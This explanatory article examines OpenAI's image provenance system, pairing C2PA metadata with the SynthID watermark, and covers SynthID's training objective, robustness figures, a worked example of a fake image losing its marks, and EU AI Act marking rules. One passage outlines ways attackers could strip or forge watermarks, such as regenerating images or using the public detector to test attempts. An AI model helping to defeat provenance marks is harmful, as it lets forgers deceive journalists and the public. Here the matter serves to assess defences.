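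OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its image generation had become a C2PA-conforming product, so other companies' validators can recognise its signature without a separate arrangement. Conformance doesn't make the metadata any harder to remove, though. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all destroy it, which leaves an image that looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

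### How SynthID works

Google DeepMind developed the SynthID watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image. The decoder takes any image and produces a score for whether the watermark is present. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark images from any model, so a company like OpenAI can add SynthID to its own models' output.

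In simplified form, the researchers look for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is an image, *f(x)* is its watermarked version and τ is a random alteration such as a crop. The function ℓ penalizes detection errors, with missed watermarks counted in the first term and false alarms in the second. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference *d* between the two versions below a limit, ε. A lower limit makes the watermark harder to see but easier to destroy.

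After training, the researchers choose a threshold score above which the decoder reports a watermark. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but causes more false alarms, so they decide what rate of false alarms is acceptable and run the decoder on sample images to find the threshold that matches it. The system can also give no verdict in doubtful cases.

The watermark can also carry a message, which is 136 bits long in the version for partner companies. When several companies use the same watermarking service, the message distinguishes their images. OpenAI's verification tool presumably relies on something like this, because it is supposed to report only marks from OpenAI, and Google also puts SynthID on its own AI images.

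### Measured robustness

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version, SynthID-O, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday alteration. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the strongest alterations. The decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks when the alterations varied randomly in strength and 99.72% when they were all at full strength, compared with 90.6% and 83.4% for the best competing method. Combinations of alterations at full strength were the hardest case. SynthID-O found 98.1% of the watermarks there, and the next-best method found 56.0%.

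These are very good results, but they come from the developer, which also chose the alterations and trained the system to withstand common ones. The test used ordinary photographs. The researchers write that logos in a few uniform colours, sparse drawings and nearly uniform images are harder to watermark. The same is probably true of many infographics. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a newsroom that checked 10,000 unmarked photos would get about ten false alarms.

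Reading the message is harder than detecting the watermark. Under the strongest alterations, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly, which leaves two or three errors in a 136-bit message. Under the strongest combinations of alterations, it read 89.46% correctly, which leaves about 14 errors. These figures exclude error correction, which can fix some of the errors. Still, an image could keep a detectable watermark while the part that identifies its source becomes unreadable.

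The 30 alterations also represent everyday use, not deliberate attacks. An attacker can try to remove the watermark by having another AI model redraw the picture, or by searching for tiny pixel changes that fool the decoder. An attacker can also try to forge the watermark on a genuine photo. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. A public detector makes attacks easier, because an attacker can use it to check whether an attempt worked. The researchers suggest limiting how fast people can query the detector, and OpenAI sets usage limits on its verification API.

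None of these figures describes OpenAI's own use of SynthID. The company doesn't disclose which version it uses or where it sets the threshold, and the card gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. On a help page in June 2026, OpenAI said that errors in its verification tool "can happen, but they are rare", but gave no number. It had removed that sentence by August.

### One image after it leaves ChatGPT

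Suppose OpenAI's checks had failed to stop the picture of the town councillor taking a bribe. The user downloads it and posts it on a social network. A second person takes a screenshot of the post, and a third heavily edits the screenshot. At each stage, a journalist could upload a copy to OpenAI's public verification tool, which looks for both marks.

| Stage | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark | What the tool could report |
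|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded file | Present | Present | Both signals |
| Copy saved from the social network | Lost if the platform removes it | Likely to survive compression and resizing | Both signals, or SynthID only |
| Screenshot | Lost | May survive | SynthID only, or no signal |
| Heavily edited screenshot | Lost | May be too damaged to detect | SynthID only, or no signal |

If an image loses its C2PA manifest and keeps only its SynthID watermark, a journalist can learn that it passed through OpenAI's tools but not how it changed there. The C2PA standard allows a watermark to be used to find a stored copy of the lost manifest, but OpenAI doesn't describe using SynthID this way.

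Even if the tool found both signals, that wouldn't establish that the bribe was invented. The councillor did shake the builder's hand, and only the envelope is false. The tool could report the same signals if a user had only asked ChatGPT to brighten the original photo. Someone could even discredit a genuine photo by having ChatGPT make a trivial edit, then circulating the marked copy as proof of a fake.

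OpenAI has become more careful in describing what these signals show. In June, it said on its help page that an image with either signal "was generated by OpenAI tools". By November, it described the tool as a check for signs that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools", which fits edited photos better. OpenAI also warns, on its help page from August, that a detected signal doesn't confirm that content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context, and doesn't identify who made it or why.

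A result of "no signal" from OpenAI's tool is not evidence that a picture is real. The picture could be a genuine photo, the output of another company's model, an OpenAI image made before the marks existed, or an OpenAI image that has lost both marks. OpenAI says the tool gives no definite conclusion in such cases.

### What was new in September

OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to its images since 2024, beginning with those from DALL·E 3. It took longer to add a watermark; in October 2025, Gowal and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had announced invisible watermarking for DALL·E 3 but had not yet released it.

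In the April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI promised an "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific watermark" and internal tools to recognise its own images. The card didn't name the watermark, but it may have meant SynthID, which also adapts its pattern to each image so that nobody can simply copy the pattern onto another. On 19 May, OpenAI announced SynthID, along with its own C2PA conformance and a preview of the public verification tool.

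The September card lists C2PA and SynthID as "expanded provenance safety tooling" for Images 2.5. The tooling has expanded since the April card, but both measures had already been in place for more than three months, and the card describes no new kind of mark for the new models. Its provenance section also omits the verification tool, the only part of the system that the public can use directly. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July and on 5 October announced an expansion of its provenance work to text in the EU.

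The card doesn't mention European law, but OpenAI has linked its provenance work to it elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) gives 2 December as the deadline for systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, is a voluntary guide to compliance. OpenAI endorsed it a day later in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), and the Commission lists the company as a signatory. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites the company's commitments under the code as a reason to extend marking to other kinds of content, including text.

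### Marks that nobody checks

Marking an image doesn't prevent the harm it does. A sexual deepfake that gets past the blocking checks will humiliate its target even if the file contains a signed record of its origin and every viewer knows the image is fake. Marking is more useful against deception, but only if someone checks for the mark before believing the image.

Most people who saw the councillor's picture in a feed would have no reason to upload it to OpenAI's website. They would learn that it was marked only if the social network checked for a mark and displayed a label. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* likewise says that the signals' usefulness depends on platforms being willing to check for them. OpenAI also offers a visible watermark, but the user has to request it in the prompt, which a forger won't do.

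OpenAI responds to such weaknesses by saying there is "no single solution to provenance". It combines metadata, which carries more detail, with a watermark, which survives more handling, and says it works with other companies and civil society on the remaining problems. The combination protects well against accidental loss, since the watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. It protects less well against deliberate removal, because an attacker can delete the metadata in seconds and then has only the watermark to defeat. A forger can also avoid both marks by using an image generator that adds neither.
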